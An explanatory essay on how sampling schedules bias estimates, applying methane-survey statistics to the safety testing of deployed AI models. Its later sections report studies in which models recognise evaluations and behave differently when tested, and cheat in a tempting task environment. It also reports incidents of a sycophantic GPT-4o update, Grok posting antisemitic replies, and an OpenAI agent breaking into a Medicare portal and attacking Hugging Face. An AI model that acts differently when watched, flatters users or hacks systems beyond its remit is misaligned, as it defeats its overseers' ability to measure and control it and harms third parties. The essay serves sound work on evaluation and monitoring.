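In *The impact of high-emission event duration* (2022), Schissel and Allen simulated pooled snapshots of fifty sites selected to resemble the Barnett Shale, an oil and gas region in Texas. They compared monthly, quarterly, half-yearly and yearly readings, and assumed perfect instruments so that any error came from sampling. About half of the emissions came from gas-driven controllers and pumps, tanks and ordinary leaks, and a yearly reading of each site was enough to estimate these accurately. The other half came from high-emission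 events, which accounted for only 1–2% of readings. If those events lasted a week, even monthly sampling had an error above 15%, and the error grew as the events became shorter.

The burst formula gives a similar figure. If each site is in a high-emission event 1.5% of the time, fifty sites have about 39 week-long events a year. With monthly readings, h/d is about 4.3, so the relative standard deviation for the events is 29%. The events supply half of the total, so the error in the total is about 15%. It would be 18% if events took up 1% of the time and 13% if they took up 2%. With yearly readings, the error in the total rises to 57%.

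These figures apply only if all events are the same size. If sizes vary, N has to be divided by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. A CV of 1 would raise the monthly error from 15% to 21%. Schissel and Allen attribute the error in their simulation to this variation in size, so it makes sense that they found an error above 15%.

Fifty sites with monthly readings produce 600 readings a year, of which about nine are taken during high-emission events. Half of the estimated total comes from those nine readings. An operator with one such site would have roughly an 83% chance of recording no event all year.

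### Tests that keep step with a cycle

Bursts that recur on a regular cycle are not independent of one another, and testing on a regular schedule can then make the error much larger. Suppose a two-day burst comes every 28 days, 13 times a year. If the bursts came at independent times, testing every 28 days would give a relative standard deviation of √((14 − 1)/13), or 100%. But if the bursts and tests both follow the same 28-day cycle, either all 13 tests fall in a burst and the estimate is 14 times the true value, or none does and the estimate is zero. The 13 tests then give no more information than the first one alone, so the relative standard deviation rises to √13, or 361%.

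This effect is called aliasing. The readings show a false pattern, in this case a constant rate, because the schedule repeatedly samples the same part of a cycle. Richards's river, sampled every Tuesday, is a milder case. Suppose a deployed model has 3 failures on each weekday and 10 on each weekend day, an average of 5 a day. If tests run every 28 days starting on a Monday, they will all fall on a Monday and the estimated total will be 40% too low. Testing every 14 or 7 days gives the same estimate. Testing every 30 days changes it, because the tests then fall on different days of the week. Twelve such tests starting on a Monday include three weekend days and give an average of 4.75 failures a day, only 5% too low.

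When the interval between readings is close to the length of the cycle but not equal to it, the readings show a slow cycle that doesn't exist. If a rate rises and falls once a day and a technician measures it every 25 hours, each reading comes one hour later in the day than the last. The readings take 24 steps, or 25 days, to go through the full daily pattern, so on a graph the daily cycle looks like a 25-day cycle, and an analyst might look for a monthly cause.

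Jordan and Cassidy's 7-hour river sampler eventually covers every hour of the day because 7 and 24 have no common factor above 1. Sampling every 8 hours would cover only three times of day, however long it continued.

### Long events are easier to catch

A survey is more likely to catch a long event than a short one, so the events it records are longer on average than events overall. Suppose a site has ten leaks in a season, none overlapping. Nine last one day each and one lasts nine days, so the average length is 18/10 = 1.8 days. The nine-day leak accounts for half of the leaking time, so if an inspector arrives at a random moment and finds a leak, there is a 50% chance it is the nine-day one. The average length of the leaks that inspectors find is therefore (½ × 9) + (½ × 1) = 5 days.

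In general, the average length of an event found this way is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which equals

mean + variance/mean

The two averages are the same only if every event has the same length. Here the variance is 5.76, so the formula gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 days. Inspectors arrive, on average, halfway through a leak, so the leaks they find have already been running for an average of 2.5 days, which is longer than the 1.8 days that the average leak lasts in total.

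Length bias can make a total too high or too low. An analyst who knows that there were ten leaks, and multiplies ten by the average length of those that inspectors found, gets 50 days of leaking instead of 18. An analyst who adds up only the leaks that inspectors found makes the opposite error, even if every length is correct. With a visit every 30 days, the inspector has a 1/30 chance of finding each one-day leak and a 9/30 chance of finding the nine-day leak. The expected sum is

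9 × (1/30) × 1 + (9/30) × 9 = 3 days

which leaves out five sixths of the leaking time.

Dividing each observed amount by the chance of observing it, as Tada and Tanakamaru do for rivers, also corrects this. A leak lasting d days has a d/30 chance of being found, so each leak an inspector finds counts as d ÷ (d/30) = 30 days, however long it lasted. This is the same as letting each snapshot represent the interval around it. The snapshot method therefore doesn't require event durations, but a total built from individual events requires both their durations and an allowance for the events nobody saw.

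### Unknown start and end dates

Sparse readings also make it hard to estimate how long a burst lasted. If one test shows a high rate and the tests before and after it are normal, the burst could have lasted for a moment or for almost two intervals. If tests are h apart, k high readings in a row put the length between (k − 1)h and (k + 1)h, assuming the rate didn't return to normal in between. In the running example, a single quarterly reading of 50 failures a week could mean anything from almost no failures to 1,300, when the burst really produced 100. *Estimating methane emission durations using continuous monitoring systems* (Daniels, 2024) makes the same point about aerial surveys of gas sites, which can give only rough durations because the time between flights is often three months or more.

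Flying more often narrows the range. Carbon Mapper, a California organisation that looks for methane from the air, surveyed the New Mexico side of the Permian Basin from 30 April to 17 May 2024 and published the results in *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026). It found super-emitters, sources that release more than 100 kilograms of methane an hour, at about 0.7% of the region's well sites, compressor stations and gas plants. It estimated that these sources released about half of the region's methane, with a range of 37–73%.

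The aircraft concentrated on two areas of 1,200 square kilometres each and covered them several times a day on some dates. The team calculated total emissions for the two areas combined in two ways. In the snapshot method, they averaged the emissions over repeated scans and assumed that this average rate held for the whole campaign, which gave 12,700 ± 920 tonnes.

The alternative was to follow each source from flight to flight and add up individual events. An event began when the aircraft detected a plume at a source that had been clean, and ended when it found the source clean again. The minimum possible duration ran from the first detection to the last. The maximum ran from the last clean observation before the event to the first clean one after it. If either observation was missing, the team used the start or end of the campaign instead. When the aircraft detected an event only once,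 the team set the minimum at 8.3 minutes, the shortest duration it had measured for any event.

| Type of event | Number | Tonnes, shortest durations | Tonnes, longest durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began and ended during the campaign | 174 | 1,360 | 7,200 |
| Began before it or continued after it | 177 | 2,440 | 5,210 |
| Active throughout | 18 | 2,180 | 2,330 |
| All events | 369 | 5,980 | 14,700 |

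The team could measure almost exactly the 18 sources that were active throughout the campaign, and those few sources made up more than a third of the total calculated with the shortest possible durations. For events that began and ended during the campaign, the total was more than five times as large with the longest possible durations as with the shortest. The median event of this type could have lasted anywhere from 2.4 to 145 hours. That range is very wide, even though the survey had far more frequent flights than a normal monitoring programme could afford.

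With the shortest durations, the event total was 47% of the snapshot total. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* attributes the gap to durations that were too short, unseen events, or both. With the longest durations, the event total was 16% above the snapshot total, even though it left out every unseen event. The team concluded that these durations were too long, because the aircraft sometimes didn't return to a source for days after a single detection.

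This comparison is weaker than the tests on rivers because the true total was never measured. The team assumes that the snapshot total is unbiased, but the flights were mostly in the daytime and emissions may follow a daily cycle, so aliasing could affect the result. Measurements from a network of towers had previously indicated that daytime surveys could overstate emissions in the Permian by as much as 27%.

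Estimates from single scans also varied a good deal. In four complete scans of the two areas, the first two gave yearly rates of 210,000 to 220,000 tonnes, and the last two gave 320,000 to 350,000. The difference came mainly from sources above 1,000 kilograms an hour. Each scan found only 2 to 11 of these, so the estimate for thousands of wells can depend on a handful of readings. The other sources together gave a steadier 180,000 to 220,000 tonnes a year. The team couldn't rule out a real change in emissions, but thought chance could explain the difference because there were so few large sources.

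Of the sources that the aircraft observed again at least two hours after first detecting them, 69% were still emitting. The median time between first and last detection was 2.4 hours, but this figure mostly reflects the flight schedule rather than how long a typical event lasts, since the aircraft observed only 2% of the sources more than three hours after the first detection.

The team also tested the figure against the missing emissions. If the unseen events lasted 2.4 hours each, they would have to occur about as often as the short events in the survey; if they lasted 8.3 minutes, they would have to be 16 times as frequent. The team therefore considers events of at least two hours more likely. Two problems keep me from accepting this argument. Correcting for the possible daytime bias removes the agreement, and the published frequency can't be right as printed. It is 2.2 events per square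 kilometre per hour, which would mean more than 5,000 an hour across the two areas, but the survey found 369 events in all.

Length bias also affects the figure, because it describes events that an aircraft caught, and the average event could be much shorter. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* cites an earlier study of two compressor stations in New York, where continuous monitors and operators' reports gave an average of 30 minutes, although a significant minority of events lasted more than five hours. Two stations of one type can't represent a whole basin, but length bias is strongest when many short events are mixed with a few long ones, as they were at these stations.

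### Choosing a duration by rule

When nobody knows how long an event lasted, analysts and regulators often assign it a fixed duration. In New Mexico, the estimated total depended almost entirely on the duration chosen. Assigning 2.4 hours to every event gave 210 tonnes and assigning 72 hours gave 6,400 tonnes, compared with 12,700 tonnes from the snapshots.

Lauvaux, Giron and colleagues (2021) faced this choice with satellite images in *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters*. They used an instrument that scans the whole globe daily, and found about 1,200 very large releases from oil and gas operations in 2019 and 2020. If images from consecutive days showed the same release, the researchers assumed it lasted 24 hours on each of those days. Otherwise they inferred its duration from the length of the plume, which shows how long the gas had been travelling downwind. They also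 calculated two extreme cases, one assuming 24 hours for every detection and one using only plume lengths.

The two extremes correspond to the two kinds of total in New Mexico. With one image a day, the snapshot method counts each detection as 24 hours, which allows for releases that began and ended between images. Using the plume length counts only the part of each release that the satellite detected, so the total is too low unless the analyst adds an estimate for missed releases.

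Lauvaux and colleagues also tested how much missing images affected their estimate, since clouds hide some countries for much of the year. They cut the coverage of Turkmenistan by about four fifths, to the level of the worst-covered country, and adjusted for the lost days. The estimate stayed within 2% of the original, but the uncertainty range was 0.96 to 1.6 million tonnes a year. This is consistent with an unbiased method, but the estimate from a single thinned record could still be far from the one based on the full record.

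In August 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that oil and gas operators report large releases that its existing reporting rules didn't cover. Operators could use records such as pressure readings to establish when a release began. If no such record existed, the proposal set a default duration of 182 days, according to EEMDL's *Emissions Event Duration Tool*, which describes software from a joint research programme of three American universities.

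Under the 182-day default, a release of 100 kilograms an hour totals 437 tonnes. If the release really lasted 2.4 hours, it emitted 240 kilograms, so the default would overstate it by a factor of about 1,800. The default could still be right for a national total. If surveys visited every site at random once every 182 days, each release they caught would have to be counted as lasting 182 days to make up for the ones they missed. The default would then be wrong for almost every individual release but right on average for the total, like the estimates of 52 and 689 in the running example.

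With more frequent surveys, the default duration of 182 days would overestimate the total. The rates of the 369 events in New Mexico add up to about 88 tonnes an hour, so counting each event for 182 days would give about 384,000 tonnes. The snapshot estimate for the same area was 270,000 tonnes for a whole year, and the aircraft found these events in less than three weeks. With only one survey a year, however, the same default would give about half of the true total for short releases. These calculations ignore the repairs that operators make after a detection.

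The EPA changed several parts of the proposal before it published the final rule in May 2024, so the 182 days is only the proposed figure. The EPA's *Revisions and Confidentiality Determinations for Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems* (2024) describes the aim as making reports reflect total methane emissions. The rule requires operators to report a release that reaches 100 kilograms an hour at any moment. For sources that already had their own calculation method, the release has to exceed the calculated emissions by that amount. The EPA dropped the proposal's second threshold, which was based on the total size of the release, and exempted blowdowns, in which operators deliberately empty equipment of gas.

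Companies objected that a release could cross the threshold for a few minutes and emit very little. EPA (2025), a reply to petitions against the rule, recounts the agency's answer that nobody had shown such releases to be common and that a remote survey was very unlikely to coincide with one. The burst formula supports the second point, since it gives a quarterly survey about a 1 in 26,000 chance of coinciding with a given five-minute release. Operators will therefore rarely have to report such releases, but the releases' total emissions could still be large if there are many of them.

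Trade associations wanted the threshold to apply only to releases that lasted at least an hour. A group of smaller producers accepted that an instantaneous threshold suited snapshot measurements, but argued that continuous monitors would need a 24-hour average to establish the rate with confidence. EPA refused to reconsider the threshold.

The reporting requirements were still in force in late October 2026. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, the EPA had moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions to 10 March 2027. It had not yet finalised a September 2025 proposal to abolish most of the wider greenhouse gas reporting programme and suspend reporting by the remaining oil and gas operators until 2034.

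## What if the moments of testing are unlike the rest of the period?

In the calculations for bursts, the first test was equally likely to come at any time. Suppose that the developer in the running example tests every two weeks, but postpones a test whenever its safety staff are busy with an incident. The burst is such an incident, so no test falls in it. Every test shows 1 failure a week, and the estimate for the year is 52 failures instead of 150. Testing every day would give the same estimate, because tests would still be postponed during the burst.

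A snapshot estimate is unbiased only if the timing of the tests is unrelated to the rate. Let w(t) be the chance of a test at moment t relative to an average moment, so that w averages 1 over the period. The average reading is then the average of w × r, and it differs from the true average rate by

average of (w × r) − average of r = cov(w, r)

The covariance is positive if tests tend to happen when the rate is high, which makes the estimate too high, and negative if they tend to happen when the rate is low, which makes it too low. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so more tests on the same kind of schedule don't change the bias.

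### Convenient timing

People mostly take measurements when it suits them, which at a gas site means working hours, when staff also do jobs that release gas. Wang, Daniels and colleagues surveyed 38 American gas sites from aircraft and drones in *Multi-scale Methane Measurements at Oil and Gas Facilities Reveal Necessary Framework*. They cite earlier work showing that liquids unloadings, in which staff clear fluid out of a well, cluster in certain parts of the working day. Their own readings of storage tanks varied more than tenfold within a day, and most of each site's readings fell within eight hours. In two of the three regions, they also ran continuous sensors for six months. Events shorter than two hours made up 49% of the total in one region and 76% in the other, where operating records linked many of them to deliberate releases.

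Suppose a site emits 10 kilograms an hour during an eight-hour working day and 4 kilograms an hour the rest of the time. Its average is 6, but a crew that visits only in working hours will always measure 10, which is 67% too high. On rivers, estimates are usually too low instead, because floods are unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to sample. A technician who missed the busiest 1% of the time on the River Exe would measure about half of the true load, however many samples they took in the other 99%.

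The simplest remedy is to choose the times at random. If night visits are expensive, the crew can make fewer of them and weight the results by hours: (8 × 10 + 16 × 4) / 24 = 6. Tada and Tanakamaru apply the same correction to rivers. It requires every part of the period to have some chance of a visit, because no weighting can estimate night values from daytime readings alone. Surprise inspections deal with the related problem of staff who prepare for a visit.

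Running an automated test costs an AI developer almost nothing at any hour. But a fixed set of questions will give much the same result whenever it is run, because the variation through the week comes from what users ask. The developer therefore also has to sample user requests at random times.

### Repair after detection

A test can also change the rate it measures. If an inspector finds a leak and a crew fixes it the next day, the reading describes the months before the visit better than the months after it. *Large Scale Controlled Experiment Demonstrates Effectiveness of Methane Leak Detection and Repair* (2024) reports on about 200 oil and gas sites where leaks persisted until somebody repaired them and the repairs lasted. Under those conditions, carrying the inspector's reading forward overstates emissions in the following months, while applying a reading taken just after the repair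 to the preceding months understates them.

The same thing can happen when a developer patches a model. Suppose a model normally has 1 serious failure a week. Once in every 12 weeks, at a random moment, users find a jailbreak that raises the rate to 5 a week until the developer fixes it. Every test finds any active jailbreak, and the developer patches it the same day. With tests every 12 weeks, a jailbreak stays active for 6 weeks on average, so the true total over 12 weeks averages 6 × 1 + 6 × 5 = 36 failures.

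| Serious failures per 12 weeks, on average | Tests every 12 weeks | Tests every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 36 | 24 |
| Estimate from readings before each patch | 60 | 36 |
| Estimate from readings after each patch | 12 | 12 |
| Straight line from each reading after a patch to the next one before a patch | 36 | 24 |

A developer who reports only what each test found will overestimate the total by 24 failures, and one who reports only the retest after the fix will underestimate it by the same amount. A developer can correct for this by keeping both readings and drawing a straight line from the reading after one patch to the reading before the next. The jump between these two readings comes at a random moment, so the errors cancel on average.

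Testing twice as often halves the bias in the example, from 24 failures to 12. Testing a hundred similar models every 12 weeks would leave the bias at 24 failures per model and only reduce the scatter. *Measurement-Informed Methane Emission Inventories Must Account for the Impact of Repair Interventions* (2025), a preprint, reaches a similar conclusion using a much more detailed simulation. It includes random variation and covers how long emitters last, how often surveys take place, how many sites they cover, the capabilities of the instruments and the effects of repairs. Accuracy depended mainly on survey frequency, and precision on sample size. The preprint therefore recommends more frequent surveys rather than larger samples for anyone who needs an unbiased figure, such as companies reporting under the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, a voluntary United Nations programme. The work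 had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and its results depend on the emission durations used in the simulation.

The size of the repair bias depends on how long the problem would have lasted if nobody had found it. A leak that would otherwise go on indefinitely runs for half a survey interval on average before an inspector finds it, but carrying the reading forward counts it for a whole interval, twice as long. If leaks would stop by themselves after a tenth of an interval on average, with a constant chance of stopping each hour, the overstatement is only 11%. The error for a single leak can be far larger. Wang and colleagues traced one large emission to a stuck valve that the operator fixed within 12 hours, so applying that reading to a whole year would overstate its duration by a factor of at least 730.

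### Tests tied to releases

Developers do much of their safety testing around a model's launch, when the safeguards are new and attackers have had little time to work on them. If the failure rate then climbs until the next release, launch tests will always measure it at its lowest.

Suppose the rate is 1 serious failure a week at launch and rises by 0.1 each week, reaching 3.6 after 26 weeks, when a new model replaces the old one. The average is 2.3 a week, so assuming the launch rate holds throughout underestimates the total by 57%. A single extra test at the end would correct the estimate if the developer drew a straight line between the two results. It would help much less if the developer ran ten tests in launch week and averaged all eleven results, which gives 1.24 a week. The ten launch tests should count as one reading because they all describe the same week.

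The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A launch attracts people who want to break the model, and the developer may fix what they find within days. Published results from later in a model's life would show the direction of the bias, but launch documents tend to describe short periods. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety document released with the model), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic also writes that its safeguards close a gap between models in practice, so the model's safety in later months depends on how well those safeguards continue to work.

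Developers can correct for this by testing models at random times after launch as well as at launch. A developer that can run only one extra test could run it on the outgoing model on the day its successor comes out.

### Models that recognise a test

Sampling a river doesn't change the sediment it carries, but a language model may behave differently if it recognizes from the prompt that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

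Let p be the failure rate in real use, q the failure rate in tests that the model recognises, and a the share of tests that it recognises. If it behaves normally in the other tests, the measured rate is

(1 − a)p + aq

and the bias is a(q − p). Suppose the model fails on 10 of every 1,000 risky requests in real use but only 2 per 1,000 in tests it recognises, and it recognises 40% of them. The measured rate is 6.8 per 1,000, which is 32% too low. With 1,000 test requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 11.9, which includes the true rate. With 100,000 requests it runs from 6.3 to 7.3, which doesn't. Sampling error shrinks as tests accumulate, but the bias stays the same, so repeating the test makes the developer more confident in a wrong number.

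How often models recognise tests depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use, using 413 test records and 333 real ones. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

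Smaller open models do worse, and some of their success apparently comes from recognising the format of a benchmark. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of these models on chat records. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts where a benchmark-style layout no longer revealed the purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models did no better than chance.

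Counting the times a model mentions being tested gives much lower figures. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and sampled three answers to each prompt. The share of answers that showed any sign of recognising a test ranged from 0.17% to 6.1% across the models. Yet the internal activations of all six distinguished tests from real conversations, with scores above 0.7, and these signals barely correlated with what the models wrote. The UK AI Security Institute also looked for such remarks in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that the model did not often say it was convinced it was in a safety evaluation. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model believes the test is real use.

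Anthropic has started to look inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of automated audit transcripts in which a judge model linked an internal recognition of the test to a concrete choice. It was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures depend on the judge and don't cover ordinary use. cheema objects that the system card doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic has published something close to a in the formula, but not q − p.

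### Does recognising a test change the score?

OpenAI has made one of the few comparisons between tests and real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they heed warnings and in similar cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test made them look less safe than they were.

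The explanation seems to be what the models took the test to be about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as the malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample. But *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model complied with requests in a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning suggested a test of ability than when it suggested a test of safety.

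Other experiments support the more familiar worry that models behave better in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This looks like direct evidence that awareness of being tested had been reducing the misbehaviour.

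*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such experiments. The researchers took 5,000 neurons linked to remarks about testing in several open models and held them at their usual level. The remarks almost disappeared, and one model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. Its refusals fell even in answers that would not have mentioned a test, and the remarks themselves explained only 4–10% of the drop. About half of the drop came from a part of the neurons' output that acts on refusal directly. Suppressing "awareness" can therefore make a model less safe partly because it also suppresses refusal.

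Telling a model that it is being tested gives mixed results. Nayan and colleagues tried different introductions to harmful requests on 35 open models. Announcing that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Announcing that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. The second announcement should not have lowered compliance if models were behaving well only for the grader. Both announcements may have made the request sound more serious. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the compliance gap exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models.

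Recognition can thus change a score substantially in some models and tests, but the evidence doesn't support a standard correction. Even the sign of q − p varies. More realistic tests should reduce a, though OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Inconsistent tool responses can still reveal that a simulation is a test, even when it is built from real conversations. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic considers its measures of awareness imperfect and thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

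### When a biased series still shows a trend

A consistent bias doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know whether risk is rising. If every reading is 32% too low, a doubling of the true rate still appears as a doubling. Similarly, daytime readings at the gas site are always 67% too high as long as its daily pattern stays the same, so they will correctly show a 10% fall in emissions. But the readings can't be used to estimate total risk or emissions unless somebody has measured the size of the bias.

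The reply fails when the bias changes. If the gas operator starts spreading its work evenly over day and night, the daytime reading falls from 10 to 6 kilograms an hour while the total stays the same. A similar apparent fall can occur when a developer switches from reporting results from before a patch to reporting results from after it, or when the human grader changes.

The bias from evaluation awareness may change with every new model. For example, a model might recognise 40% of tests and fail on 10 of every 1,000 risky requests in real use, but one fifth as often in the tests it recognises. Its successor has the same one-fifth ratio, but recognises 70% of tests and fails on 12 per 1,000 in real use. The measured rate falls by 22%, from 6.8 to 5.3 per 1,000, although the true rate has risen by 20%.

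Recognition appears to be shifting this quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The effect on behaviour can also change between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in a task environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

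| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fall between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| Cheating with the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

Both rows show an improvement, but its size depends on one sentence in the prompt. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

Tracking a model's awareness of being tested alongside its score would help, if that awareness is measured consistently. The model's mentions of testing are not a reliable measure. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model improved on Opus 4.5 in voiced awareness but can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

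The trend argument is safest for repeated tests of one unchanged model, because the recognition rate and its effect are less likely to change. For each new version, the developer needs a new comparison between tests and real use. In the OpenAI study, the gap between test and real use differed by up to 27 percentage points from one model to another, so a correction calculated for one model could have been badly wrong for the next.

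## What changes a deployed model's risk between tests?

A test result applies to one version of a model, running with particular instructions, tools and safeguards, for a particular mix of users. Any of these can change before the next test. Some changes last, some end within days, and some build up over months.

### Steps

A new model version usually changes the risk all at once. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in the year after its May 2024 launch, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that pace, two or three updates would fall between tests six months apart.

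*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early comparison of model versions. Its first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer yes whatever the number, and the June version tended to answer no. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test could not show that it had lost an ability.

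A developer can also change the system around a model without changing the model itself. According to *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), an answer may depend on retrieved documents, stored memories, tools, a safety policy, the rule that sends each request to a larger or smaller model, and the people who review doubtful cases. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-support model is allowed to explain a refund but not to issue one. If the operator lifts that restriction, the model makes mistakes as often as before, so a test that only counts wrong answers would show no change, but each mistake can now send money to the wrong person.

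Safeguards can also switch off automatically. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its computing limit may respond to heavy traffic by shortening the context the model reads, retrieving fewer documents or disabling the verifier that checks answers before users see them. This is a design concern, not a measured result, but it would raise the chance of harm when exposure is highest.

Suppose that for 10% of the time, traffic doubles and failures per session are five times as common because the verifier is off. If the ordinary hazard is 1, the average hazard is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1.9. Multiplying average traffic (1.1) by the average failure rate (1.4) gives 1.54, which is 19% too low. A developer who tests only in quiet hours would measure a failure rate of 1 and get 1.1, which is 42% too low. Hydrologists have the same problem when they estimate how much pollution a river carries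 if its water is dirtier at high flow.

### Bursts

A published jailbreak causes a burst of risk if the developer patches it soon afterward. A faulty update that the developer withdraws also causes a burst, and several companies have published dates for their faulty updates.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted only about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

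xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on the social network X in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. One of the old instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which made it reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. A test made up of polite questions might therefore have missed much of the problem.

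The start date is uncertain. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had already added an instruction to Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that instruction contributed, the burst could have lasted up to about four days.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the computers that run its Claude models. The faults made answers worse, though Anthropic doesn't report that they made answers dangerous. The longest began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers on 29 August, and 16% of requests went to them in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed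 a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to all platforms on 18 September.

The last six days before the fix produced more misrouted requests than the previous 24 days if traffic was constant and an average of more than 3.2% of requests were misrouted over those six days. Misrouted requests were also concentrated among some users, because a user whose request went to a wrong server usually stayed on it for follow-up questions.

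The other two faults came from changes made on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers until 2 September. The other sometimes made models discard the most likely next word, and Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August.

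The last case involves an internal agent rather than a product. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the break-in to around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian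 PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

The table compares each case with a schedule of tests six months apart. The last column gives the chance that a test would happen while the fault was present, if the test were equally likely to come at any time.

| Case | Began | Developer knew | Ended | Length | Chance of a test during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | 5 days | 2.7% |
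| Grok update | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | 16 hours | 0.4% |
| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | After late August | 4–18 September | 30–44 days | 16–24% |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, lost words | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 September | 9–10 days | 5% |
| Agent in Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 19 June | About 1 hour | 0.02% |

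The Medicare figure is the chance of catching the break-in itself. The underlying risk probably lasted much longer, for as long as OpenAI ran such agents without the usual safeguards, and a well-designed test could have revealed it even on a day without a break-in.

These cases can't show how long faults usually last, because companies can only report the faults they notice, and they notice conspicuous ones sooner. People could see that a chatbot was praising Hitler without a special test, but a fault that slightly increased a model's willingness to help with a crime could last for months without anyone complaining.

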